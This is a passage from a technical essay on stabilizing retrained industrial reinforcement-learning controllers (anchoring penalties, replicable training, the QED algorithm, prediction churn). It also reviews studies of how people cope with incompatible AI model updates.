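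Compatibility losses accumulate in the same way. If each update keeps 97% of the previous version's correct answers, and lost answers never come back, the twelfth update keeps about 69% of the original version's correct answers (0.97^12).

The result depends on which version the penalty refers to, its anchor. Suppose the best setpoint rises by 0.3°C every month, and the penalty is just strong enough that training settles halfway between the anchor and the current best:

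| Anchor | Total change after 1 update | Total change after 12 updates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3°C | 3.6°C |
| The latest version | 0.15°C | 3.3°C |
| A fixed release | 0.15°C | 1.8°C |

Anchoring to the latest version delays the change by about a month but barely reduces it, because the anchor moves along with the policy. This method suits random differences between training runs, which have no consistent direction. Anchoring to a fixed release keeps the policy close to the behavior that the operators learned and the manuals describe, and it would also give separately trained policies a common reference. But by the end of the year, the plant runs 1.8°C away from its best setpoint, and the gap keeps growing.

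Zhou, Li and Zhu (2026), in *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control*, study the related problem of planning a series of updates in advance. Each deployed policy becomes the benchmark for the next, so they choose the whole schedule at once, limiting the expected number of updates that perform worse than their predecessor. Their analysis favors frequent updates when improvements are clear and longer waits when they are noisy. But the limit doesn't account for how much worse an update performs, or for changes in behavior that don't affect performance.

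A plant could use both anchors, with a light penalty for departing from the latest version and a firm limit on the distance from a fixed release. Eventually, drift will make the fixed release's responses unacceptable in common conditions. That would be a sensible time to hold a full review, train the operators on the current policy and make it the new fixed release.

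## The case for training that reaches the same policy each time

A penalty that keeps a new controller close to the old one also preserves responses that the old one acquired by chance. Operators could instead use a training method whose result depends less on chance. If every run on the same plant ended at the same policy, retraining would change the controller's behavior only when the plant had changed. Fixing the random seed isn't enough, because retraining usually uses new data.

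### Replicability

In 2022, Impagliazzo and colleagues proposed a definition of replicability for learning algorithms in general, and two groups applied it to reinforcement learning the following year. Karbasi, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Replicability in Reinforcement Learning*, call a training procedure A ρ-replicable if

Pr[A(S, r) = A(S′, r)] ≥ 1 − ρ

Here S and S′ are two datasets drawn independently from the same source, r is a string of random numbers that both runs share, and A(S, r) is the policy that training produces from S and r. With ρ = 0.05, two runs produce exactly the same policy at least 95% of the time.

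*Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a small grid world that has two goals. An ordinary algorithm produced one policy that was more likely to reach the left goal and another more likely to reach the right.

Both groups make runs agree by rounding. Suppose one run estimates that a setpoint uses 361.9 kW, another estimates 362.1 kW, and both round to the nearest multiple of 4. The first gets 360 and the second gets 364, so rounding has increased the disagreement from 0.2 kW to 4 kW. More data won't fix this if the true value is 362, the boundary between rounding to 360 and rounding to 364, because the estimates will keep falling on both sides of it.

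The solution is to shift the whole grid of rounded values by a random amount that both runs share. A boundary then falls between the two estimates only 5% of the time (0.2/4), and otherwise both runs round to the same number. Rounding introduces an error of up to 2 kW. If all their rounded values match and they break ties in the same way, the runs also choose the same actions.

### The price in data

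Halving the chance of disagreement on a given grid, ρ, requires the two estimates to be twice as close. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so this takes four times as much data. The data requirement therefore grows with 1/ρ², and cutting ρ from 10% to 1% takes 100 times as much data.

The number of values matters even more. A controller compares many actions in many states, and a disagreement about one value can change the policy. If there are N combinations of state and action, each value has to match with a failure probability of about ρ/N, which takes N² times as much data per value. Karbasi and colleagues' basic algorithm needs roughly

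N³ / ((1 − γ)³ε²ρ²)

samples to estimate every action value to within ε, where γ is the discount factor. Without replicability, about N / ((1 − γ)³ε²) samples are enough. Suppose a plant describes its state by 25 bands of weather and load and considers ten settings in each, so that N is 250. With ρ = 0.1, replicability multiplies the data requirement by N²/ρ², or about 6 million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

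Karbasi and colleagues also prove that two kinds of algorithm can't do better than N³/ρ²: those that estimate action values and draw random numbers separately for each one, and those that produce policies without using any internal randomness. The result applies to problems with finitely many states and actions, where the algorithm can request a sample of what follows any action in any state. A working plant doesn't allow such sampling, because nobody can put it into an arbitrary state on request.

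The argument for the 1/ρ² term comes from coin tossing. Suppose an algorithm has to answer "high" for a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and "low" for one that lands heads 55% of the time. Once its random numbers are fixed, its chance of answering "high" changes smoothly as the coin's bias moves from 55% to 60%. At some bias in between, it answers "high" about half the time, and two runs often disagree. More data narrows the range of biases where this happens, but only in proportion to the square root of the number of tosses.

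An algorithm can avoid the N³ requirement by coordinating its random choices across values. Karbasi and colleagues describe one that needs only N², but its running time grows exponentially with N. More recent work may have reduced the requirement a lot. According to *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025), Hopkins and colleagues showed the same year that replicability can add little or nothing to the requirement when the states and actions can be listed.

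### Larger problems and neural networks

A plant with continuous temperatures and flows has too many states to list. The 2025 paper by Eaton and colleagues extends replicability to problems where the value of an action is a weighted sum of d known features, such as the load or the outdoor temperature. Training fits the weights with ridge regression, a standard method that penalizes large weights, and then rounds them to a random grid shared across training runs.

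This works because ridge regression has a single best solution, which both runs approach as they collect data. A neural network can usually represent nearly the same policy with many different sets of weights, so two runs could round to quite different weights.

When the algorithm has to explore for itself, the amount of data needed for the guarantees grows with d⁵⁶, where d is the number of features, so doubling d multiplies the amount by about 70 quadrillion. The method needed far less data in practice. When Eaton and colleagues ran a version of it 100 times on CartPole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, a fraction of an existing dataset was enough for runs to reach identical weights.

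They also tried the idea on neural networks that play the Atari games Ms. Pac-Man and Breakout. They rounded the networks' estimated action values to a fixed grid, trained 15 runs of each variant, and compared the actions the runs chose in states recorded from expert play. Rounding increased agreement, while regularization (a penalty that discourages extreme solutions) did little by itself. But with rounding alone, the Breakout policies earned a low return because they often agreed on poor actions. Combining rounding with regularization kept most of the added agreement and brought the return within the normal range for ordinary training.

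The Atari result is encouraging, but the rounding guarantee doesn't cover the networks used in the experiment. Atari agents also choose from a short list of actions, so the experiment doesn't show that rounding would help a controller that chooses a continuous setpoint.

### Short lists of possible policies

Operators could also cope if retraining always produced one of a few familiar versions of the controller. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning*, call an algorithm k-list replicable if, with high probability, it returns a policy from a list of at most k policies. The list depends only on the problem, and the runs don't have to share random numbers.

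Near-ties between actions can enormously increase the number of policies that training might return. In a problem with ten states and 20 time steps, a policy consists of 200 separate choices. If each choice is between two almost equally good actions, ordinary training could return any of 2²⁰⁰ policies.

Zhang and colleagues' planner goes through the actions in a fixed order and takes the first one whose estimated value is within some tolerance of the best, instead of following the usual rule of taking the best. It draws the tolerance at random once per run. If the algorithm can sample any state and action accurately enough, there are at most SAH + 1 possible policies for S states, A actions and H steps, which is 401 in the example. An algorithm that has to explore for itself needs a longer list of possible policies, but the length still grows only as a polynomial in S, A and H.

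Under this rule, the controller in the earlier 1 kW near-tie takes the first setpoint on its list unless that setpoint appears to use over 10 kW more than the other. With the same errors as before, two runs disagree at most about 0.15% of the time, compared with 46% without the rule.

The rule moves the difficult cases to the edge of the tolerance. If the first setpoint is truly 10 kW worse than the best, each run accepts it half the time, so two runs disagree half the time. Drawing the tolerance at random makes it unlikely that a real difference falls that near the limit. The rule also wastes energy, because the controller will usually accept a setpoint that is 8 kW worse than the best, whereas ordinary training wasted an average of at most about 0.5 kW in the earlier calculation. Plant operators would therefore want the smallest tolerance that clearly exceeds the estimation error.

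A fixed order, like a penalty for leaving the old setpoint, settles near-ties by a rule instead of by noise. But engineers can choose the order themselves, for example by putting first the settings that operators find most natural.

Zhang and colleagues combined their planner with standard algorithms on three simple control tasks and repeated each experiment 25 times. A larger tolerance made performance more stable but lower. On a harder Atari game, adding the planner raised the score by more than 10%. These results measure return, so they don't show how often the runs chose the same actions. The planner handles only discrete actions, although engineers could divide a setpoint's range into steps of, say, one degree.

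### When the plant itself has changed

Replicability is defined for two datasets from the same source. If a plant retrains its controller in October on data from a fouled heat exchanger, that data no longer comes from the same source as April's. Weather alone could cause the same problem, since July and January data describe different conditions even if the equipment hasn't changed. In these cases, the definition doesn't guarantee that the two policies will match.

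Rounding also turns gradual drift into occasional jumps. Suppose the power use of some setting rises by 0.5 kW a month and the grid spacing is 4 kW. The rounded value stays the same for about eight months and then jumps by 4 kW, at which point the controller may switch to a different setpoint. This resembles updating the policy rarely, but at unscheduled times.

A controller's actions also make consistency harder to achieve, because they affect the data it learns from. In their proof for algorithms that explore, Eaton and colleagues assume that two training runs have followed identical policies so far, so that the next batch of data comes from the same source in both. Once the runs diverge, they visit different states and collect different data. A plant's successive controllers learn from different data from the start, because each new version is trained partly on data that earlier versions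 produced.

If engineers trained the controller already in service another way, they have no reason to expect the first policy from a replicable method to resemble it. Adopting the method would then be an update that operators have to learn about.

Replicable training can therefore remove policy differences caused by chance, but not those caused by changes in the plant or its data. If engineers know that chance rarely changes the policy, they can treat a different response after retraining as evidence of such a change and look for the cause.

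### Behavior-consistent reinforcement learning

Most operators do not need exact agreement. Karbasi and colleagues also study a weaker requirement, under which two policies only have to be close in every state and the runs need not share random numbers. The amount of data needed then grows with N instead of N³. Their method gives each action a probability that rises smoothly with its estimated value, so a small error in the estimates changes the probabilities only slightly.

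Hussing and colleagues developed a similar idea for neural networks in 2026. In symbols, their measure of behavioral consistency is

V = average of D(πᵢ(·|s), πⱼ(·|s)) over pairs of runs i and j and over states s

where D is a measure of difference such as the KL divergence, and states count in proportion to how often the trained policies visit them. A lower V means more consistent behavior. All the runs take place in the same unchanging environment. Unlike replicability, V measures how close policies are on average, so a low value doesn't guarantee that any particular two runs will match.

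Hussing and colleagues want consistency between runs that have no information about each other, so they can't penalize departures from another run's policy, as the previous approach would. Instead, they pull every run toward a reference that is always available, the policy that chooses all actions with equal probability. Policies that stay close to this reference also stay close to one another.

A parameter called the temperature, α, controls how random the policy's choices are. In state s, the policy chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), where Q(s, a) is the action's estimated value. At a low temperature it nearly always takes the action with the highest estimated value, and at a high temperature it chooses almost at random.

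Hussing and colleagues prove a theorem about two runs with estimates Q₁ and Q₂ that choose from a finite set of actions. If both use the same temperature in state s, and

α ≥ (largest difference between Q₁(s, a) and Q₂(s, a) over all actions) / κ

then the KL divergence between their policies in that state is at most 2κ. The proof writes the logarithm of the ratio between the two runs' probabilities as a sum of two terms:

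ln(π₁/π₂) = (Q₁ − Q₂)/α + ln(Z₂/Z₁)

Z₁ and Z₂ are the sums that make each policy's probabilities add up to 1. The temperature is high enough that neither term can exceed κ.

Suppose one run values two actions at 1.0 and 0.8, and another values them at 0.8 and 1.0. The largest difference is 0.2, and the runs prefer opposite actions. The last column gives the value a run expects to lose, by its own estimates, compared with always taking its preferred action:

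| Temperature | Chance of taking own preferred action | KL divergence | Limit from the theorem | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52.5% | 0.005 | 0.2 | 0.095 |
| 0.2 | 73.1% | 0.46 | 2 | 0.054 |
| 0.02 | 99.995% | 10 | 20 | 0.00001 |

The divergence at temperature 2 is tiny because both policies are nearly random. Tossing a coin to choose between the two actions would lose 0.1, so the policies retain almost nothing learned in training about these actions. This kind of agreement between controllers would be of little use to an operator.

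A second theorem shows why the randomness can be temporary. If two runs use the same temperature and make exact updates, each update shrinks the largest difference between their estimates by a factor of γ. With γ = 0.99, the difference falls to 1% of its starting size after about 460 updates. Training should therefore start at a high temperature and lower it to a chosen minimum as the difference shrinks, which leaves both runs close to the best policy.

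### The QED algorithm

In practice, a training run has no access to another run's estimates. Many algorithms already train two value networks side by side on the same data, and Hussing and colleagues use the disagreement between the two networks as a stand-in for disagreement between runs. They call the method Q-value Expectile Disagreement (QED).

At each state, QED draws eight actions from the current policy and computes how much the two networks disagree about each. It then takes an expectile of the eight differences, a kind of average that gives extra weight to the larger ones. The temperature is

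expectile of the differences / (k × number of action dimensions)

subject to a minimum and a maximum. A smaller k gives a higher temperature and more consistent runs. The minimum is the temperature that ordinary training would have used, so QED only ever adds randomness. Hussing and colleagues avoid using the largest difference over all possible actions, as in the theorem, because it could come from an action that neither network knows anything about.

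Across 18 tasks, the two networks' disagreement early in training explained 77% of the variation in how much separate runs eventually disagreed. This shows that the stand-in can predict which tasks will produce inconsistent runs. But QED sets the temperature state by state, and the comparison doesn't test whether the stand-in identifies the right states within a task. Two networks that learn from the same data can also share mistakes that a separate run would not make.

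High temperatures can also ruin training. Hussing and colleagues demonstrate this on a toy problem with good actions near −2 and 2, where the recorded data covers only actions between −3 and 0. At a temperature of 0.1, the policy learned the good action near −2. At 0.15, it spread over the whole range, relied on value estimates for actions outside the data, and drifted toward actions with falsely high estimates. They therefore added QED only to algorithms with protection against such errors. These were a version of the widely used soft actor-critic (SAC) algorithm and MAD-SAC, which also trains on data from a learned model of the environment.

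### What QED achieved

Hussing and colleagues tested both algorithms on 18 simulated control tasks, such as walking, running and balancing a pole, with ten seeds per task. QED reduced the divergence between runs about a hundredfold, and the return stayed about the same when k was well chosen. At the tightest setting, MAD-SAC lost roughly 5% of its return and SAC lost over 10%.

With MAD-SAC, tighter settings also reduced the spread in returns by up to half. They did not do so with SAC, because some runs became unstable and failed to learn. Making actions more consistent therefore doesn't always make returns more consistent. Fixing a high temperature also brought runs closer, but at the lowest divergence its mean return was about 7% below QED's.

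These figures don't show how much of the improvement is just added randomness. Suppose two policies choose setpoints from bell curves centered 1°F apart, each with a standard deviation of 0.1°F. Their KL divergence is 50. If both standard deviations grow to 1°F, the divergence falls to 0.5, even though the centers are still 1°F apart.

Hussing and colleagues answer part of this objection by measuring the distance between actions directly. They ran MAD-SAC's policies for 100 steps and added up the distances between the actions of different runs. QED reduced the total substantially, and tighter settings tended to reduce it further, so the average actions had moved closer. On the running task where ordinary training had produced a hop, a walk and a jump, every QED policy they showed began with a wide jump.

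They also describe several limitations:

- The two value networks can take a long time to agree, and it isn't clear when their agreement is a good sign that training can reduce the randomness.
- Runs need more experience to reach the same return.
- Tasks with more action dimensions have a sharper tradeoff between consistency and return.
- The divergence often stays above 1, which they consider an important threshold for similar behavior over many steps.

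The theorem also does not cover the experiments. It assumes a finite set of actions and the same temperature in both runs, but the simulated robots had continuous actions and each run set its own temperature.

The additional experience could matter more to a plant than the 5% of return. A simulated robot can practice for another million steps overnight, but the cooling controller gained only about 300 samples a day. QED would be easiest to use where engineers can train on a simulator, as Yokogawa did for the distillation column. QED has not yet been tested on the problem that plants face, which is retraining a controller after the environment has drifted so that it still behaves like the last version.

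### Sensitivity to the training sample

Work on classifiers suggests that training on several versions of the data could also make runs more alike. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) studied models that predict properties of molecules and materials, such as whether a compound is toxic. They retrained each model on random resamples of the same training set. Between two retrainings, average accuracy differed by only 1.3–4.2 percentage points across nine datasets, but the predicted class changed for 8.0–21.8% of test cases. They call this cross-sample churn. It is measured between finished models, whereas policy churn occurs within a single run.

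Bagging trains several networks, each on its own resample of the data, and averages their predictions. It reduced churn on every dataset. With five networks, churn fell by 40–54% with no loss of accuracy, but the method required five times as much computation. Averaging five networks that had all trained on the same resample made no consistent difference. The cooling controller's ten networks all learned from the same data, so averaging them might do little to stabilize the controller when the data change.

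Prastalo and Jablonka's own method, twin-bootstrap, trains two networks together on different resamples and penalizes disagreement between them. It cut churn by a median of 65% compared with ordinary training, and by a median of 45% compared with bagging two networks, which takes the same amount of computation. Accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average but by 7.1 points on one dataset. The right penalty strength also varied a lot. The value they chose for small networks reduced accuracy by 26 points on an image task with a large pretrained network, which needed a penalty 30 times weaker.

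In three of the tests, the models predicted a number instead of a class, which is closer to choosing a setpoint. When a model was retrained, the two versions' predictions differed by 42–57% of the model's average error. Bagging with five networks cut this difference by 55–58%, more than twin-bootstrap did, but required more computation.

On one dataset, more training data reduced churn only slightly, from 18.2% with 200 molecules to 16.1% with 968, and churn rose and fell in between. On the three most unbalanced datasets, predictions for the rarer class changed two to four times as often as those for the more common class. If controllers behave similarly, retraining would change their responses to faults, which are rare, more than their responses to ordinary conditions.

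### Using one extra run as a warning

A plant that can't eliminate disagreement between runs can still use it. Prastalo and Jablonka trained additional models and ranked test cases by how much the models disagreed about them. With one extra training run, the top 30% of cases contained 48–83% of the changes that retraining caused, depending on the dataset. A random 30% would contain about 30% of them. With ten runs in all, the figure was 58–100%. (A figure caption in the paper lists this higher range under one extra run, but the detailed results list it under ten runs.) The ranking also worked better than using a single model's own uncertainty.

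Before putting a controller into service, engineers could train another policy on resampled data, include it in the comparison on logged conditions suggested earlier, and list the conditions where the setpoints differ by more than a degree or two. Operators would then know which responses are likely to change at the next update. The plant could also use fixed rules for those conditions, or give them more weight in a penalty for departing from the old controller.

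Prastalo and Jablonka warn that a stable prediction can still be wrong, and that their measure doesn't cover changes in the conditions where a model is used. For example, two policies that both learned to compensate for a faulty sensor would agree perfectly until someone fixed the sensor.

### Reasons to keep runs different

Hussing and colleagues end by asking when differences between runs are worth preserving, since many tasks have several good solutions. One reason is that engineers can train several policies and keep the best. If returns vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5%, the best of five runs will be about 6% above average, assuming a normal distribution and accurate testing. That is slightly more than MAD-SAC lost at its most consistent setting, so a plant that trained for consistency could lose some return and also miss the gain from choosing the best run. The gain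 from choosing can be large, as with Cowling's robot arm, which started reliably under only one of four seeds.

Differences between runs also reveal uncertainty. The cooling controller became more cautious when its ten networks disagreed, and the extra-run warning depends entirely on disagreement between runs. A method that makes every run agree could remove this signal without improving the shared answer, as happened with the rounded policies on Breakout. If a company used identical policies at many similar plants, they could also all fail in the same way at the same time.

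These are good reasons to want variety during development, but operators don't have to experience it. Engineers can train ten different policies, test them and put the best one into service. After that, it matters to operators that later versions resemble the one they know. Training that reaches the same policy each time would achieve this only if that policy were the one in service, whereas a penalty can preserve whichever policy the engineers chose.

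## Whether incompatible updates harm the people who work with them

The case for keeping a controller familiar depends on operators performing worse when it changes. The four approaches differ on how much worse they perform and for how long. A plant can retrain often and explain what changed if operators can relearn a controller within a few shifts. But if relearning takes months, the plant may replace a slightly better controller before its benefits have made up for the disruption. The most direct evidence comes from an online game, and there seem to be no comparable experiments on control-room operators.

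### The inspection game

Bansal and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to play a game set on an assembly line. The worker had to decide whether each object on the line was defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer. The worker could accept it or press a "compute" button, which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a right recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one lost 16.

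The game's software assigned the true answers at random, so workers couldn't learn to spot defects themselves, only to predict when Marvin would be wrong. Marvin's errors followed a rule about visible features. For example, it might be wrong about every blue square. Workers had to work out the rule to make money, because checking everything earned nothing and so, on average, did accepting everything. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so the average payoff from accepting everything was 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0.

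At round 75 of the 150-round game, the researchers replaced Marvin with a version that was right 85% of the time. The error rule stayed the same in one group, but in the other two it changed from using two features to using three. A compatible update might narrow the errors from blue squares to small blue squares, so workers could still trust Marvin wherever they had learned to. An incompatible update introduced errors on objects that the old Marvin had got right.

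Compatible updates improved the workers' results. With an incompatible update, workers did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin. Their performance fell after round 75 and then stabilized again as they learned the new rule.

Both new rules had three features, so the incompatible one was no more complicated. But workers given the incompatible update had to discover its three-feature rule to stop losing money, while those given the compatible update could ignore it without losing anything.

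### What a broken expectation costs

Because of the payoffs, a better model can leave people worse off. Suppose a worker has learned the old rule perfectly and accepts exactly the 80% of recommendations that were always right. The new model is wrong about 15% of objects. Suppose also that a third of those errors, or 5% of all objects, fall where the worker trusts the model.

| Situation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Cents per round |
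|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, rule learned | 80% | 0% | 3.2 |
| Compatible update, old habits | 80% | 0% | 3.2 |
| Incompatible update, old habits | 75% | 5% | 2.2 |
| Either update, new rule learned | 85% | 0% | 3.4 |
| Either update, worker accepts everything | 85% | 15% | 1.0 |

With the better model, a worker earns 0.2 cents more per round than with the old one after learning the new rule, but 1.0 cent less while keeping the old habits. Over the 75 rounds after the update, a worker with the old model would earn 240 cents. A worker who takes n rounds to learn the new rule would earn 2.2n + 3.4(75 − n) cents, which is less than 240 if n is more than 12.5. The new errors appear in only one round in 20, so about 54% of workers would not have seen one after 12 rounds.

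More generally, an update loses money unless relearning takes less than a sixth of the time until the next update (0.2/1.2). A worker who overreacts to a bad surprise by checking everything does worse still, earning nothing, compared with 2.2 cents for carrying on as before.

These figures depend on where the new errors fall. If all 15% were among the trusted objects, a worker who kept the old habits would earn only 0.2 cents a round, and would have to relearn within a sixteenth of the time. The figures also depend on the penalty for a wrong answer, which Bansal and colleagues set high to imitate high-stakes work. If the penalty were 4 cents instead of 16, a worker with the old habits would earn 2.8 cents a round and could spend up to a third of the time relearning. The harm would be smaller but would still exceed the gain.

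### Complicated and random errors

Relearning also depends on how simple the new errors are. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) used the same game without updates to study how people first learn a rule. They hired 25 workers per condition and dropped the worst-performing quarter to remove careless answers, which probably also removed some honest slow learners.

One worker's record shows how uneven the learning was. Marvin was wrong about small circles. The worker first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and learned to distrust those too, and then made another mistake on a red one before realizing that color didn't matter. Most of the mistakes came before round 45. The rule involved two of the game's three visible features, and the worker got immediate feedback on every wrong decision.

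Workers earned more when a single combination of features explained Marvin's errors than when two did, such as red squares and small circles. They generally earned less when more features were visible. Errors that followed the rule only some of the time were also harder to learn.

Random errors also reduce earnings in a way that learning cannot fix. With these payoffs, accepting an answer is worthwhile only if Marvin has more than an 80% chance of being right, because 4 × 0.8 = 16 × 0.2. If the new errors are scattered at random among the trusted objects, Marvin is still right about 94% of the time on those objects (75/80), so the worker should keep accepting its answers and absorb the losses. In the region where the old model always failed, the new one is right only half the time, too rarely to trust. Even a perfect learner would therefore stay at 2.2 cents a round, about 31% less than was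 possible with the less accurate old model.

Chance differences between training runs could affect operators in the same way, though mainly in conditions where the new controller does something actually wrong.

### Whether people notice an update

Workers in the inspection game lost 16 cents whenever the new model misled them, which gave them a clear signal. Other systems give weaker signals. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) asked 252 online participants to identify people in American Civil War photographs using face recognition. Each participant did eight searches, and for each one the software randomly picked an old or a new model without telling them which.

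After each search, participants judged whether the model had changed since the previous one. They were right 48.9% of the time, about as good as guessing. They answered "different" in 57% of cases where the model had changed and in 62% of cases where it hadn't. The old model returned an average of 378 candidates per search and the new one about 20, but participants relied mostly on how accurate the results seemed. The photograph usually changed between searches too, which made it hard to tell a different model from a harder photograph. An operator has the same difficulty identifying the effect of a new controller when the weather changes in the same week.

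People still behaved differently with the new model, spending about 17 seconds less per search and looking through about 12 fewer results. Believing that the model had changed made almost no difference to what they did. People can evidently adjust to a model's output without realizing that it comes from a new version.

Mohanty and colleagues report that the new model improved human performance only slightly. Participants found 62.6% of the correct matches in the model's results, up from 56.1% with the old model, and were no more precise. These figures exclude matches that the model failed to retrieve. In a separate benchmark, the old model retrieved 54% of correct matches and the new one 76%. Multiplying the two rates gives a rough estimate that people found about 30% of all matches with the old model and 48% with the new one. If the estimate is close, the update helped a good deal.

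The experiment is poor evidence for or against harm, because eight searches with randomly alternating models gave participants little chance to form expectations that an update could break.

Mohanty and colleagues also followed ten experienced users of a photo-identification site for two weeks. The users knew a new model was available and could switch between it and the old one, but nobody told them how the models differed. They preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and both together for 19. One user found a likely match that the old model ranked second and the new model didn't return at all.

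They also invented explanations. Some thought the new model was better at matching eyes and ears, while another thought the old one considered a wider range of features. One found the old model slower, although both took the same time. Operators who are told only that there is a "new version" may form similar theories, and a crew could then act on a wrong one.

### Changed reasons, same advice

People also react to changes that don't affect the quality of the advice. In the experiments in *Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023), an AI advised people on 30 decisions, and halfway through they were told it had been updated. The update changed only the explanations, which named the two features that had counted most. Every group got the same advice. In one experiment, with 361 valid participants, people judged whether mushrooms were poisonous. In two others, with 394 and 412, they predicted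 whether borrowers would default.

The change in explanations had no reliable effect on how often people followed the advice, but it did affect how people who knew something about the subject felt about the model. When the explanations for loan decisions changed from seemingly irrelevant features, such as the month of the loan, to sensible ones, such as income, satisfaction rose by about 0.38 standard deviations compared with a group whose explanations stayed the same, and it fell by about 0.39 when the change went the other way.

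This limits the inspection-game result but does not contradict it. Surprise alone did not make people abandon good advice, at least over 15 decisions. But participants received no feedback on accuracy, and the update introduced no errors for them to discover.

Two details are more worrying for plants. First, the more people thought the explanations had changed, the more accurate they believed the new model to be. Operators who make the same assumption would trust an updated controller most when it had changed most. Second, the effects on satisfaction were larger among the 27–29% of participants who could answer all three questions about how the old model behaved. Experienced operators have more expectations for an update to break than participants who had just seen 15 mushrooms.

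### How slowly expectations change

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalyzed an experiment in which 240 people each made 30 decisions with an AI's help. After each decision, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. The estimate didn't change in 67.3% of cases.

On average, people changed their estimates about half as much as Bayesian updating, a standard statistical rule, prescribes. Among the estimates that changed, the average change was about 95% of the prescribed amount. This second figure excludes unchanged estimates, so it doesn't show that people are nearly ideal learners. Some estimates may also have stayed the same because of rounding or fatigue. But larger surprises were more likely to produce a change, which suggests that people may ignore small differences between controller versions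 for some time and then revise their expectations sharply.

The experiment did not involve updates, but the statistical rule shows why long experience could slow relearning. Suppose an operator has seen a controller handle a certain condition well on 95 of 100 occasions. After an update, it does so only half the time. The operator should step in once the estimated success rate falls below 80%. If the operator doesn't know about the update and counts all occasions equally, the estimate after n new occasions is

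(95 + 0.5n) / (100 + n)

This estimate falls to 80% after 50 occasions. Suppose the operator knows that this response has changed and gives the old record the weight of only ten occasions. The estimate becomes (9.5 + 0.5n) / (10 + n), which reaches 80% after five. If the condition occurs once a week, that takes five weeks instead of about a year. Real operators don't calculate like this, but the example shows how much an accurate notice could help.

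### Drivers and over-the-air updates

Drivers who use driver-assistance systems resemble plant operators more closely, because the software acts and the person supervises. Manufacturers can change these systems remotely, so their functions can change from one drive to the next, according to a report from the US National Academies. The report links a strong understanding of the systems to better performance in safety-critical situations. It also says that drivers mostly learn about them from the owner's manual, which often doesn't list the systems fitted to the car.

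In a doctoral dissertation, *Driver's mental model assessment on ADAS after over-the-air updates*, Kim (2024) studied how drivers come to understand a changed system. Features shared by the old and new systems were associated with better understanding, and inconsistencies between them were associated with more difficulty. This agrees with the inspection game, but drivers' understanding is only indirect evidence of how safely they drove.

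Kim also found that trying a new system didn't always improve drivers' understanding of it. Drivers who had used a collision-warning system were more confident but understood it no better, while those who had used a system that helped control the car understood it better but were not necessarily more confident. A likely reason is that a steering or speed controller acts constantly, whereas a collision system does almost nothing until an emergency. A plant controller also acts constantly in ordinary operation, but operators see its response to faults only when a fault occurs. After a few quiet weeks with a new version, they could therefore become more confident about that response without understanding it any better.

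Mohanty and colleagues describe what happened after Tesla released a new test version of its driving software in September 2023. One driver had to take over when the car swerved toward a highway median at high speed, and several others reported similar problems. Anecdotes like this show how little time a person may have to discover that a system has changed, though they can't show whether updates cause more harm than they prevent.

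### What carries over to a plant

In the inspection game, no action took effect until the worker approved it, whereas a plant controller acts first and the operator has to notice a bad action and reverse it. An operator's mistaken expectation about the controller therefore does more harm, especially in a fast process. The harm is smaller where the process is slow and automatic limits return the plant to its old rules, as they did with Luo and colleagues' cooling controller.

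Because the controller acts first, an update can also bring gains before operators understand it. Marvin's extra accuracy was worth nothing until workers learned to use it, but a more efficient controller saves energy from its first hour. Suppose a new version saves $100 a day, while missed and needless interventions cost $400 a day until operators have learned how it behaves. The update pays for itself if that learning takes less than a quarter of the time until the next update. With an update every six weeks, operators have about ten days. With nightly updates they have six hours, less than one shift, although a nightly change should usually be smaller and cost less.

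Operators also see trends instead of being told whether each action was right. A level that starts to climb gives them a warning that Marvin's workers never had, which reduces the harm from a single bad action. But relearning from trends is slower, because nobody tells operators afterward that a different setpoint would have been better, and the controller's effects are mixed with those of weather and load.

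Operators' expertise is probably the best reason to expect less harm than in the game, which deliberately made knowledge of the task useless. An operator who knows the process can see that a valve is moving the wrong way, whatever the previous version used to do. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019), an account of the research for general readers, mentions plans to extend the game to users with different levels of expertise, so the original result should not be taken to show how experts would perform. Long experience with the old version can also make an operator slower to stop relying on it.

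But operators intervene rarely, which would slow their relearning, and this difference is likely to matter most. Marvin's workers made 75 decisions after the update in a single sitting. An operator who steps in once a month would need more than six years to make as many. Even an operator who learned twice as fast as the online workers could take months to relearn, and the interventions in the meantime would be the ones with the most at stake.

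These differences suggest that incompatible updates do little harm in ordinary operation, where the controller runs itself and operators can judge its actions from their knowledge of the process. During faults, the harm could be larger than in the game. Strange-looking actions could also lead people to interrupt a controller that is behaving well, as the Yokkaichi operators' phone calls asking to stop the AI suggest. This kind of harm would largely not be measured in the game.

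### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could extend the test of update summaries proposed earlier by having working operators use a realistic plant simulator, probably in part-time sessions over several weeks. One group would then keep the old controller, another would get a new policy that acts much like it, and a third would get a policy that acts differently. All three policies should earn the same return and handle the same faults equally well without operator intervention, so that any difference between the groups would come from the operators' familiarity with the controller's behavior.

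Before each simulated fault, operators would predict what the controller was about to do. The researchers would record how long operators took to step in, how often they failed to step in when needed and how often they stepped in needlessly. Half of the operators in each group with an updated controller would get a summary of the changes. Repeating the faults after a week, a month and three months would show how long relearning takes, if operators kept using the simulator at a realistic rate in between.

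The study would need about 100 independent fault trials per group to detect a fall in correct interventions from 90% to 75% between two groups, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Twenty operators facing eight faults each would provide 160 trials per group, which leaves some allowance for similarity among one person's responses. The main expense would be recruiting 60 operators who are available for weeks.

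If the group with the unfamiliar policy recovered within a few sessions, it would be hard to argue against frequent retraining with good notices. If it still missed more faults after three months, a plant would have good reason to give up some energy savings to keep a controller its operators already know.

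## Whether similar actions make a controller familiar to its operators

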